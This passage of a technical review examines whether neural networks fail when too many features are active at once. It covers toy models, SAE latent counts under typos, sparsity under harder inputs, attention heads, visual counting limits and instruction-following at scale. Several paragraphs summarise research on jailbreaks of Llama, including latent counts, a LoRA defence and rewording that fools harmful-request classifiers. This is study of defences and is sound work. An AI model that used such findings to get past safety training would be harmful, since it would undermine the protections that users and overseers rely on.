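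Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, kept the 50 neurons and 100 inputs, removed the bypass, and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, the network still learned half the functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the best solution without superposition. Every exponent they tried from 2.5 to 8 had the same effect. A higher power penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones, so ignoring half the functions gives a higher loss than approximating all of them.

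They then worked out how the network does it. Each input excites a set of five to seven neurons, its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output layer identifies an input by which neurons are active. When the researchers moved the activity caused by one input onto the codeword of another with the same number of neurons, the strongest output was always the second input's. This is much better evidence that the network uses this code than a low loss would be. The code resembles the sparse random connections in the construction of Hänni and colleagues, but it has a single layer and no error correction. With this code, the outputs are too small, rising by about 0.81 for each unit of input according to Shi and colleagues, because shrinking them limits leakage into outputs that should be zero.

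Borobia and colleagues found the same dependence on the loss. For each of their networks, they calculated how many features must be active before some feature becomes impossible to recover with any linear readout and threshold. One was enough with squared error, but with the fourth power of the error the number rose with width, reaching 10.5 at a width of 400, compared with the 10.8 predicted from three narrower widths. These numbers describe the worst case, and 10.5 is close to ½√d, the worst-case limit for evenly spread directions.

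Both sides of the dispute therefore seem to be right about the networks they studied. Training can produce computation in superposition, but the loss matters, and training with squared error did not produce it on this task. Language models are trained with a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct next token, so neither result settles whether they learn to compute in superposition. This matters for overload because a network that gives 50 functions a neuron each and ignores the others cannot be overloaded. It always gets the ignored functions wrong, but it computes the 50 correctly even when all its inputs are active.

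The shared code lacks this protection. A neuron that serves one active input belongs to about ten other codewords, so when k of the 100 inputs are active, it also serves about 0.1 × (k − 1) other active inputs. With two active inputs, the average in training, that is 0.1. With eleven, it is 1, and a typical neuron gets as much input from other features as from its own. Since the inputs range from −1 to 1, about half of the other active inputs would push a shared neuron down, and could turn it off when it should respond to a positive input. One would therefore expect misses as well as false positives, but the published results are for inputs with two active features on average.

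### The missing experiment

Either this network or the toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions would be enough for a direct test. The training inputs should have a hard cap on the number of active features, for example four, because an average of two still allows inputs with many more. If each of 100 features is active 2% of the time, about one input in 1,000 has eight or more active. A training run as long as that of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim would contain roughly 760,000 such inputs, so the network would already have had some training on the condition that the test is meant to introduce.

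Training must also run long enough. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy network with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for its features not to overlap. At 99% sparsity, 82% of the features appeared to be in superposition after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. Rare features take longer to learn, so an undertrained network could fail on dense inputs for that reason alone. The network should also represent every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes full representation from partial representation, which leaves out some features. The network would miss those features however many were active, adding errors unrelated to overload.

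The test would then add active features one at a time, keeping their strengths unchanged. At each step, it would compare the sparsely trained network with a second network trained with that number of active features. Errors that both networks make reflect the limits of the layer and the training method. Errors that only the sparsely trained network makes come from the mismatch between the number of active features in training and in the test. The same kind of mismatch accounted for most of the excess errors in the overfilled Bloom filter.

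These experiments need a separate control for unfamiliar combinations of features. As *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes, two independent features that are each active with probability p are active together with probability p², so raising p from 2% to 20% makes a given pair a hundred times as common. The features should therefore come in groups that occur together in training. The test inputs could then have few or many active features, in familiar or unfamiliar combinations. With the cap at four, the familiar inputs with many active features would consist of several whole groups, each seen in training but never all at once, so some unfamiliar pairs are unavoidable. Testing the groups two at a time would estimate how much harm those pairs do by themselves.

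If errors rise with the number of active features even after accounting for the pairs, the cause is overload. If errors appear mainly when groups are broken up, however many features are active, the cause is the learned arrangement, and the number of active features would be the wrong measure to monitor. To judge how abrupt the failure is, the experiment would have to record both raw and thresholded readouts, and both the share of features misread and the share of inputs with any error.

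## Whether unfamiliar inputs activate more features in language models

The number of active features in a language model depends on the input, whereas in a toy network the experimenter sets it. A distribution shift can therefore overload a language model only if it makes more features active at once. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether this happens. One found that misspelt text and successful jailbreaks activate more SAE latents, while the other found that harder inputs make a model's final activation sparser.

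### More latents on misspelt text and jailbreaks

It is hard to find inputs that are certainly unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, therefore trained a small version of GPT-2, with 25 million parameters and eight layers. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. Each character was one token (the unit a language model processes), so a typo could not change how many tokens a word took up.

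They then added one typo to each of a chosen share of the words, by swapping two neighbouring letters, hitting a nearby key or changing the capitalisation. They used an SAE trained on the same clean stories to count the distinct latents active anywhere in a passage. At layer 6, this count rose almost linearly with the share of words with typos, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had one.

Suresh and colleagues also studied Llama 3.1 8B, using a published SAE with 65,536 latents at layer 19 of 32. They added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and again found more active latents as the typos increased. On MMLU-CF, a similar exam designed to exclude questions that models may have seen in training, the increase reached about 10% when 75% of the words had typos.

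Jailbreaks are prompts written to make a model fulfil requests that it was trained to refuse. Of 9,938 jailbreaks given to Llama, 46% succeeded, according to another language model that graded the replies. This time the researchers counted active latents only at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins, and found more on successful jailbreaks than on unsuccessful ones. Of the 100 latents most correlated with success, successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 on average and unsuccessful ones 5.3. This is weaker evidence than the overall count, because choosing latents for their correlation with success almost guarantees such a gap.

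Even the extra latents in the overall count could be a result of complying rather than a cause. At the last token, the model has probably begun to prepare its reply. One of the successful prompts asked for a scene in which a private investigator hunts for a famous author's address, and writing that scene surely takes more features than a one-line refusal. Another possibility is that more elaborate prompts both activate more features and succeed more often.

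### Sparser final states on harder questions

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, did not use SAEs. They looked at the coordinates of an activation, meaning the d numbers that make it up, and measured how much of its squared length lies in the largest few:

Top-10% Energy = (sum of h² over the largest tenth of the coordinates) / (sum of h² over all coordinates),

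where h is the value of a coordinate. A higher figure means a sparser activation. They took it from the last layer at the last token of the prompt, in Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 billion to about 70 billion parameters, and asked the models for an answer without step-by-step reasoning.

The inputs were made harder in four ways: with more difficult mathematics, with five or ten extra wrong options in multiple-choice questions, with context that contradicts what the model knows, and with background text of up to 64,000 tokens. The last activation became sparser in all four cases. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems in five levels of difficulty, the correlation between difficulty and each of three sparsity measures had an absolute value above 0.89 for Qwen2.5-7B.

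That correlation describes the trend across the five levels, and the correlation across individual questions is far weaker. On DeepMath-103K, a larger collection of mathematics problems, the correlation between difficulty and Top-10% Energy was 0.13 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.27 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Difficulty therefore accounts for about 2% and 7% of the variation in Top-10% Energy between questions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is noisy on single examples.

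To find out why unfamiliar inputs produce sparser activations, Jin and colleagues trained transformers on an artificial set of facts linked by logical rules. Only the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, showed the pattern clearly, and the differences were small. After 2,500 training steps, the top 5% of coordinates held 29.6% of the energy on memorised facts and 30.1% on the hardest new ones. During a longer run, the figure for training examples rose to about 32% and then fell to 28% while accuracy stayed high. They conclude that training makes activations dense for familiar inputs, and that activations for unfamiliar inputs stay sparse because this process is incomplete for them.

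However, difficulty and unfamiliarity are hard to separate in this experiment. Facts that followed from rules with one or two steps were harder than facts that needed three or more, because questions about the short rules often had several valid answers. The sparser activations may reflect this ambiguity rather than distance from the training data.

### Why the two results are compatible

| | Suresh and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
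|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Typos, jailbreaks | Harder problems, more options, false context, longer context |
| Layer | 6 of 8 in the small model, 19 of 32 in Llama | Last |
| Position | Whole passage for typos, last token for jailbreaks | Last token |
| Measure | Number of non-zero SAE latents | Concentration in a few coordinates |
| Result | More latents | Sparser activation |

In superposition, each feature's direction spreads over many coordinates, so the sparsity of the coordinates need not follow the number of active features. If the directions are random, with Gaussian entries, the coordinates of the activation follow a bell curve. The largest 5% in magnitude then hold about 28% of the total energy, however wide the curve is. The next table compares this with the case where each feature has its own coordinate, for a layer of width 4,096 and features of equal strength.

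| How the layer stores features | Top-5% Energy, 40 active | Top-5% Energy, 400 active |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate per feature | 100% | 51% |
| Random directions | 28% | 28% |

Top-5% Energy falls as more features become active in the first case, but does not change in the second. The artificial-facts model ended training at 27.8%, almost exactly the bell-curve value, which is compatible with nearly any number of features. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the figure was 57% even with an ordinary sentence as context, so some coordinates must be much larger than a bell curve would produce. A change in those few coordinates could make the activation sparser even if the number of active features stayed the same or rose.

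The result also depends on the layer. Jin and colleagues found little change with context length in the middle layers and a sharp divergence only near the end of the model. At layer 8 of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the relationship on DeepMath-103K reversed, with a correlation of −0.09. The last layer is specialized for choosing the next token, so sparser activation there is weak evidence about how many features are active in earlier layers.

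Finally, the number of latents active across a whole passage is a poor estimate of k, because each token has its own activation and features interfere only within the same activation. Suppose ten tokens each activate 20 latents, ten shared by all the tokens and ten unique to each. The passage then activates 110 different latents. If typos make the tokens less alike, so that each has seven shared latents and 13 unique ones, the total rises by about a quarter to 137, although each token still activates 20.

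One would expect this kind of growth to produce the almost linear rise in the small GPT-2, because each word received at most one typo, so a higher typo rate damaged more words without damaging any word more severely. In Llama, an unusual spelling also often splits a word into more tokens, and a longer sequence gives more latents a chance to appear. The small GPT-2 avoids this problem because it takes characters as input. Only the jailbreak count by Suresh and colleagues measures the load on a single activation; their other counts do not.

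### Extra latents without extra features

An SAE may also have more active latents simply because the activation is unlike those it was trained on. Suppose a model represents "this word is misspelt" as a single direction. An SAE trained on correctly spelt stories would have no latent for that direction and could only approximate it by combining several other latents. One extra feature in the model would then appear as several extra latents in the SAE.

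Unfamiliar content can also push latents over their thresholds by chance. Suppose the parts of an activation unrelated to a latent push it randomly, and the latent becomes non-zero when the push exceeds 3.2 times its typical size. In an SAE with 65,536 latents, about 45 would be active by chance. If an unusual input makes the pushes 10% larger, the number rises to about 120, even though the model has no new features. Real latents do not behave this randomly, but the example shows how much a small change in the pushes can alter a count that includes every non-zero latent, however weak.

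Suresh and colleagues found that the SAE's reconstruction error also tended to rise on unfamiliar inputs, which suggests that this problem was present. They treat a high count and a high error as two signs that an activation is hard to describe in familiar terms, and combine them in a detector. This is a sensible way to measure unfamiliarity, but it does not require the model itself to have more active features. Repeating the experiment with SAEs from three other random starting points gave nearly the same results, but all of these SAEs learned from the same clean stories and would share the same bias. Training an SAE on a mixture of clean and misspelt text would be a better check.

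The concern is weaker for Llama. Its SAE was trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots that presumably contains many typos, and Llama itself had also seen typos in training. The increase in latents was smaller than in the small GPT-2, which would be expected if unfamiliarity caused part of the increase, but the comparison is rough because the models and texts differed.

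An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025), has a similar strength and weakness. They shuffled the words of texts and the patches of images. SAEs trained on normal inputs had more active latents the more thoroughly the inputs were shuffled, with the largest increases in the middle layers. Shuffling a text doesn't change its words, so the increase came from how they were combined. The model itself could well be activating more features, because ordinary context narrows down what an ambiguous word means, and a scrambled context may leave several meanings active at once.

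The same study also trained SAEs on a vision model's activations for pure noise. Many of the latents responded to a coherent category of natural images, such as one kind of object. For some latents, adding the latent's direction made the model assign that category to all 32 images in a neutral set. So noise does activate directions that the model uses. But this experiment did not compare the number of active features on noise and on normal images. The experiment that counted active features used SAEs trained only on normal inputs.

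### Accuracy falls first and levels off later

If a model tolerates a certain load and then fails, its accuracy should stay level as typos increase, then drop. The MMLU results of Suresh and colleagues show nearly the opposite pattern. With typos in only 5% of the words, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-4o mini's fell from 82.1% to 74.9% with typos in 5% of the words, and to 68.8% with typos in 75%. Each additional typo therefore lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy about 17 times as much over the first 5% of words as over the next 70%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, which reasons before it answers, also lost almost five points at 5%, although most of its written reasoning suggested that it had noticed the typos.

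Overload should do most of its damage at high typo rates. If the number of active latents in Llama rose roughly linearly with the typo rate, and was up 10% at a rate of 75%, it was up only 0.7% at a rate of 5%. In the earlier example of a layer with a million features, the expected number of false positives grew as about the 12th power of the number of active features. By that rule, false positives would increase by 9% at the lower typo rate and triple at the higher one. A 9% increase is unlikely to explain why Llama lost almost a quarter of its correct answers at the 5% typo rate.

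There could still be a cliff below 5%. Each question might also fail suddenly but at a different load, which would make the average decline smoothly. But then about half of the questions that GPT-4o mini eventually stopped answering correctly would have to fail within the first 5% of typos, and the rest would have to be spread over the next 70%. The experiment cannot exclude this because the published typo rates have no step between zero and 5%, but it doesn't support it either.

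Memorisation is a more likely explanation for part of the early drop. Many models have probably seen MMLU questions in training, and a small change in wording may disrupt recall of a memorised answer. On MMLU-CF, which should prevent memorisation, Llama lost 7.4 points at a typo rate of 75%, less than half of what it lost on MMLU at 5%. GPT-4o mini lost 5.8 points, compared with 13.3 on MMLU. The test shows, as Suresh and colleagues intended, that memorisation does not explain the whole effect. It also suggests that the steepest part of the MMLU curve is a bad guide to how models respond to unfamiliar text in general.

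Typos remove information as well as adding active features, and the lost information would lower accuracy even in a model with unlimited width. An experiment to isolate the effect of more active features would have to add them without removing information from the question.

### Training activations back toward a reference

Suresh and colleagues also tested whether the unusual latents cause failures. They averaged the strength of each layer-19 latent over the jailbreaks that Llama had refused. They then trained small adjustments (LoRA) to the attention weights in earlier layers so that the latents of successful jailbreaks moved towards this average. On 1,988 new jailbreaks, the success rate fell from 46% to 7%. Accuracy on MMLU hardly changed, and refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell from 3.5% to 3.0%.

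The intervention clearly works and its side effects are small, but it is much weaker as evidence about overload. The reference is an average over prompts that the model refused, so training towards it should lead the model into the state that precedes a refusal, however many features that state contains. The reference also isn't sparse, because a latent that was active on just one refused prompt has an average above zero. It therefore has far more non-zero entries than any single activation. The training matches the strengths of latents without directly lowering their number, and the published results don't include the number of active latents after training.

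A second experiment applied the same method to Spoken-SQuAD, a reading test unrelated to refusal. Its passages are transcripts from speech-recognition software and include the software's errors. The reference was the average for the original passages, which don't have those errors. The score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct answer.

| Passages | Before training | After training | Gain |
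|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy transcripts | 49.5% | 58.3% | 8.9 points |
| Clean originals | 60.0% | 67.9% | 7.9 points |

Training improved the model's score on questions about clean text almost as much as on questions about noisy transcripts, so the difference between the two shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.5. About nine tenths of the gain on noisy transcripts was therefore not specific to noise. Suresh and colleagues describe the gap as nearly closed because the trained model scored almost as well on noisy transcripts as the original model did on clean text. The score counts only exact matches, so training may simply have made the model more likely to copy a short answer from the passage, which would help on both kinds of text.

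A more specific test would take the activation from an input that the model gets wrong and compare the effect of removing only the extra latents with that of removing the same number of other latents at random. If the number of active features were the problem, both removals should help, provided that the random one spared the features needed for the answer. If only the first helped, the identity of the extra features would matter more than their number. The reverse experiment would add features at normal strength to the activation of a familiar input and record when the answer becomes wrong.

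### Rewording changes which features are active

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, October 2026) gives evidence that which latents are active can change without a change in how many are active. Mei and Ma altered 1,000 short English prompts in six ways that left a chosen phrase in place. They added an unrelated sentence, a competing task, an instruction about how to respond, a label such as "Prompt:" at the start, or punctuation, or they replaced a word. In 27 published SAEs for eight language models, they then compared the latents active at the phrase's last token before and after each alteration.

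These counts are for a single activation, unlike the counts for whole passages. The SAEs also don't fix the number of active latents, so a higher load could show up as a higher count. Mei and Ma report the percentage of latents active on the altered prompt that are new, and the percentage of those active on the original prompt that disappeared. The remaining latents in each set are common to both prompts, so the two percentages give the approximate change in the total.

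| Change to the prompt | New latents | Lost latents | Implied change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence | 46% | 47% | −1% |
| Competing task | 49% | 49% | +1% |
| Instruction about the response | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Format label | 50% | 48% | +4% |
| Extra punctuation | 20% | 19% | +1% |
| Replaced word | 13% | 13% | 0% |

Adding context or a label replaced about half of the active latents but left the total almost unchanged. These figures are averages over all 27 SAEs, so increases in some models could cancel out decreases in others. The alterations were also mild, and each produced ordinary English that the models would process easily. More extreme inputs might also raise the total.

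The replacements were partly systematic. For each prompt and type of alteration, Mei and Ma selected up to 20 latents that responded to at least four of five versions of the alteration, with at least 80% of those responses in the same direction. On versions not used for the selection, these latents changed in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly chosen candidates. Decreases made up more than half of the total change in the selected latents for every type of alteration, and 77% for format labels. Among the latents that responded most, the added text therefore weakened existing features more than it strengthened or introduced others.

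In the Pythia language models, most of this effect came through attention. When Mei and Ma prevented later tokens from attending to the added text, the change in the selected latents fell to 6% of its original size with an unrelated sentence and to 10% with a competing task.

Replacing features can be enough to cause errors. Mei and Ma trained two linear classifiers to recognise harmful requests from the SAE latents of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and altered the requests in the same six ways. This changed 4% to 10% of the classifiers' decisions, depending on the model and the alteration. Setting the selected latents, usually about 20, back to their original values reversed 72% of the errors in each classifier. This correction affected only the classifiers, so it does not show that the language models' own later layers made similar mistakes. Still, as in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiment,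 a readout failed on new combinations of features although the load had probably hardly changed.

### Longer contexts

Long inputs may also activate many features at once, because a token late in a document can draw on everything before it. *Priors in Time* (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of two language models' activations at each position in texts from the Pile, a large text collection. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways in which a set of activations varies, and the estimates rose steadily with position. The paper concludes that activations become denser as a text goes on, and that the number of concepts needed to explain them depends on the context.

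However, a set of activations can have a high intrinsic dimension even if k, the number of features active in each one, is small. If each of 1,000 texts activated just one feature, different for each text, the set would vary in very many ways even though k was always 1. Texts are more alike at the beginning than later on, which alone could make the dimension rise with position. The result is compatible with more features being active at later positions, but counting the active features at each position would give much better evidence.

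The long-context results of Jin and colleagues are inconclusive. When they extended the background from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, the sparsity of the middle layers hardly changed and the final layers became sparser, but coordinates are an unreliable guide to features for the reasons above. Even if activity grows with length, long documents in the training data would have trained the model on high activity. Length would then raise activity above training levels mainly when an input is longer than the training texts or contains more relevant facts than a normal document of the same length.

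## How attention heads and vision-language models behave under rising load

Another way to look for overload is to give a model more things to keep apart and count its errors. The load in these tests is the number of words, objects or instructions. None of the tests measures the number of active features, k, so k may or may not have risen with the load.

### Attention heads that detect repeated words

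An attention head lets one position in a text draw on earlier positions, giving each a weight so that the weights add up to 1. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, searched the 144 heads in GPT-2 small for ones that test whether the current token has appeared before, and four stood out. They gave the first occurrence of a repeated word over 50 times as much attention as an unrelated earlier word usually gets, and they almost never missed a repeat. Like a Bloom filter, they sometimes responded to words that had not appeared, especially synonyms of words that had.

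If these heads work like Bloom filters, they should produce more false positives as more distinct tokens come before the one they are checking. Balogh varied that number from 5 to 180. In the first test, texts with more distinct tokens were also longer, and a head in layer 3 (L3H0) fitted the Bloom formula with an R² of 0.99. Balogh then padded every text to 200 tokens. L3H0 now gave a false positive on every new token, even after only five distinct tokens, and so did ordinary heads chosen for comparison. L3H0 attends to whatever came earlier, and its original curve had followed the length of the text.

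| Distinct tokens | L1H11 | L0H1 | L0H5 | L3H0 and ordinary heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 20 | 97.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 180 | 100% | 4.0% | 0.7% | 100% |

L1H11 still follows the Bloom formula, with about 5 bits, 0.86 hash functions and an R² of 1.0, but this is much weaker evidence than the R² suggests. Three of the five points are at 100%, which any curve that levels off there would match, so the fit uses two parameters to match two informative points. A real Bloom filter also can't have fewer than one hash function.

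A simpler account fits about as well. If each earlier token has an 18% chance of triggering a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 63% for five tokens and 98% for 20. Errors would then rise only because the head makes more comparisons, not because a shared memory fills up. However, 18% seems too high. Balogh found that, in ordinary sentences, L1H11 responded to only about 1% of words whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to that of the earlier word.

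Thinly spread attention might also explain the false positives. A new token counts as a false positive when its attention passes 0.1, and in a related analysis Balogh applies this threshold to the total attention across all earlier tokens. If the load test did the same, replacing padding with real tokens would raise the total even for a head that spread its attention evenly. One could check this by filling the same number of positions with repeats of a few tokens instead of padding. If false positives still rose with the number of distinct tokens, spread attention could not be the reason.

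The other two heads, L0H1 and L0H5, hardly fail. At 180 tokens, a Bloom filter with 64 bits, one for each dimension of the head, would have a false-positive rate above 94%. The heads can do better because each earlier token has its own activation, and they can compare the current token with each of these. So a long list of items in the context doesn't necessarily overload any layer, and a test that only lengthens the list may not raise k much.

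### Counting and searching in crowded images

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) asked four models that take images as well as text (GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Gemini model) to count between 1 and 20 coloured shapes. Accuracy was very high up to about five objects and dropped sharply from six. Image generators asked to draw a given number of animals or foods showed a similar limit.

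This looks like overload, but the models' accuracy also depended on what the objects had in common. It was highest when every object had its own colour and shape, lowest when all the objects were identical, and in between when they shared one of the two properties. An image of identical objects presumably activates the fewest distinct features, so a simple limit on k would predict the reverse order. Collisions between similar objects explain the results better. The prompt might too, because it asked the models to describe each object before giving the total, and it is easier to keep track of what has been counted when every description is different.

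A search task separates the effect of similarity from the effect of number more clearly. The models had to say whether a target was present among 4 to 50 other objects. When the target was the only green shape among red circles, they were always right, however many circles there were. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number of objects grew.

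In a third task, the models listed the objects in a scene. Campbell and colleagues counted "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares one property and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and may lead a model to report a yellow X. Errors were most common in scenes with the most triplets, though they also rose with the number of objects. If colours and shapes are random, the expected number of triplets grows roughly as the cube of the number of objects, so ten objects have about 12 times as many as five. The growth in triplets alone could therefore make accuracy fall steeply as objects are added.

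But such collisions can also happen without superposition. Suppose a layer has perpendicular directions for red, green, L and T, and adds up the directions of everything in the image. A red L with a green T gives red + green + L + T, and so does a red T with a green L. No readout can distinguish the two images, although no directions overlap and only four features are active. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the task of keeping track of which properties belong together. A wider layer should reduce interference between overlapping directions, but it would not remove this ambiguity. Comparing models of different widths, trained on the same images, would therefore help to distinguish interference from binding failures.

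Splitting objects across separate images improves accuracy, as one would expect if objects in the same image interfere with each other. Campbell and colleagues showed models pairs of objects either in one image or in separate images within the same prompt. With separate images, GPT-4V's accuracy at naming every property rose from 85% to 100%, and GPT-4o's accuracy at naming relations between objects rose from 88% to 98%. The prompt contained the same objects in both cases, so their total number does not explain the difference.

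In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) kept a single image but drew three horizontal lines across it and told the model to scan it strip by strip. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct counts for flat shapes.

| Objects | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with lines | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-VL with lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 | 65 | 18 | 41 |
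| 12 | 12 | 40 | 1 | 45 |
| 14 | 1 | 34 | 1 | 13 |
| 16 | 3 | 39 | 1 | 59 |
| 18 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 13 | 26 | 14 | 77 |

Without lines, GPT-4o's accuracy falls from 42% to 1% between 10 and 14 objects, as sudden a failure as any in this literature. The drop is sudden partly because a count that is off by one gets the same zero as a count that is off by ten. Accuracy partly recovers at 20 objects, which suggests that the models sometimes guess a round number.

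The lines raise GPT-4o's score at every load. The gain for Qwen2.5-VL, a smaller model from Alibaba, is less convincing because its scores with lines are high for 12, 16 and 20 objects but low for 14 and 18. Three lines make four strips, so a model that assumed each strip held the same number of objects would be right only when the total was a multiple of four.

The number of objects alone predicts these failures poorly. In Izadi and colleagues' search task, GPT-4o scored 0.25 out of 1 with 40 flat shapes but 0.89 with 40 objects in a three-dimensional scene. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still describes errors beyond about five objects as a consistent finding, but the evaluations it cites are from 2023 to 2025. A search found no scores on these tasks for the frontier models of late 2026, so the limit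 may have changed considerably.

### Look-alike objects and missing training

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, looked for the source of these errors in Qwen2.5-VL. They compared the model's average activations for single objects of each colour and shape, and found that objects sharing one property had partly similar activations. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from separate codes for colour and shape, and at 0.63 with the pattern expected from a distinct code for every combination. In crowded scenes, the model's attention went mainly to distractors that shared a property with the target.

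This supports the idea that representations of similar-looking objects collide, but the link between overlap and errors is a correlation, because the experiment did not change the overlap and measure the effect on accuracy. Two green objects also have similar activations because both are green, so their activations would overlap even in a layer with spare dimensions.

Haputhanthri and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to count up to 10 objects and tested it on 11 to 15. When it had to answer immediately, its accuracy dropped to 0% for the larger counts. When it had learned to write down the coordinates of each object first, it generalised well. The failure when answering immediately is what one would expect from a network trained at low load and used at high load. But none of the fine-tuning examples had an answer above 10, so the model may simply have learned to give only answers in that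 range.

Their search experiment supports this second explanation. They trained the model on scenes of 50 objects with at most one target, then tested it on scenes with up to 50 targets. More targets make the task easier and the objects more alike, so the load, if anything, falls, but the model that answered immediately still failed to generalise. To separate overload from missing training in the counting task, one could include answers up to 15 in the fine-tuning data but only for simple scenes, such as rows of identical dots, and then test on varied scenes.

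### More instructions at once

The best behavioural evidence that performance on text tasks can decline suddenly comes from IFScale, a 2025 test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues. They asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 given words. Kutomanov (2026) reviews their results in *Instruction Capacity*. The best model included only 68% of the words when given 500. Accuracy fell steadily in GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and steeply from the start in GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect up to a critical number of words, then declined quickly and became erratic. At high load, most errors were omissions.

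A threshold in the strongest models would worry a safety researcher, because tests below it would look reassuring. It is less clear that interference between features causes the threshold. A reasoning model can copy the list and tick off the words, so accuracy may hold up until the list is too long for the model to check completely. Longer lists also lengthen the prompt and the model's report, and prompts with hundreds of instructions are probably rare in training. To hold both lengths constant, one could give the model 500 words every time, require only a marked subset, and fix the length of the report. If the threshold stayed at the same number of required words, that would count against prompt length as the cause.

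Performance can also appear to collapse because an answer counts as a success only if it follows every rule. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), models received between 10 and 160 rules. Kutomanov's review reports that by 80 rules, almost every answer from all five models broke at least one. Such a drop could occur without interference. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all of 10 rules 60% of the time and all of 80 rules less than 2% of the time.

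Success rates on single instructions give a baseline for judging whether instructions interfere with each other. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) lists GPT-4o's success rates on 15 kinds of instruction given one at a time, which range from 62% for a specific character count to 100% for adding a title. If the instructions did not affect each other, GPT-4o would satisfy all 15 at once only about 20% of the time, the product of these rates. Only a rate below that product would suggest interference, and even then two of the instructions might conflict. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), instruction-following rates fell from 0.56–0.88 with two instructions to 0.39–0.66 with ten, but results at two loads give little information about the shape of the decline.

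Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, avoids conflicts by using rules that each replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model has to copy the text and make all the replacements. Aligning the output word by word with the correct version separates three kinds of error: losing the place in the text, applying a rule wrongly, and making a replacement where no rule applies (a false positive, which Kutomanov calls a misfire).

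Seven smaller models from OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA fell to 50% correct replacements at an estimated 10 to 36 rules. Their success rates declined gradually toward that point. In GPT-4.1 mini, each doubling of the number of rules cut the odds of a correct replacement by about 43%, enough to lower a 95% success rate to 92%. In two of the seven models, the number of rules hardly mattered within the range tested. However, the curves were fitted using smooth formulas, which would tend to blur a sudden drop if there was one.

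In GPT-4o mini, at most 16% of the apparent rule-following failures counted by an earlier method were wrong replacements at the right place in the text. In the rest, either the model lost its place, for example by skipping lines or looping, or the method couldn't match the lines. Misfires also fit the Bloom filter poorly. They affected only 0.66% of the words that should have stayed the same, and some occurred even with a single rule, where interference among many rules can't be the cause.

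### Facts that compete for recall

Tests of recall also mostly show a gradual decline. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of values for a set of keys and asked for the latest value of each key. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of outdated values doubled, with no initial plateau. This held for models from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters. Input length was not the main cause. According to Kutomanov's review, when inputs were the same length, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two keys to below 5% with 46.

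Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models a list of name-task pairs and asked which task belonged to one of the names. They fitted an S-shaped curve to recall in models of up to about 3 billion parameters. On the steepest fitted curve, recall falls from 90% to 10% of the way between chance and its single-pair level as the number of pairs grows about elevenfold. The same caveat about smooth formulas applies.

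Text length matters more here. With the number of pairs fixed at eight, adding 256 tokens of irrelevant text lowered median recall from 54% to 20%. Adding pairs also makes the list longer, so the main experiment mixes the effects of pair count and length. Ravulapalli and Chadha suggest varying the number of pairs while keeping the total length and the position of the relevant pair constant.

They also tested directly whether overlap causes the errors, which few behavioural studies do. For each trial, they measured how much the activations for the names overlapped. In all seven models, the position of a pair in the list predicted errors, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.84. Adding overlap as a predictor raised the AUROC by less than 0.005. When a model gave the wrong task, that task was paired with the most similar name no more often than chance. This is evidence against the simplest version of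 overload, in which a readout picks up the most strongly overlapping competitor. It isn't conclusive, because harmful overlap could occur in later layers or at other tokens.

### When attention finds the right letter

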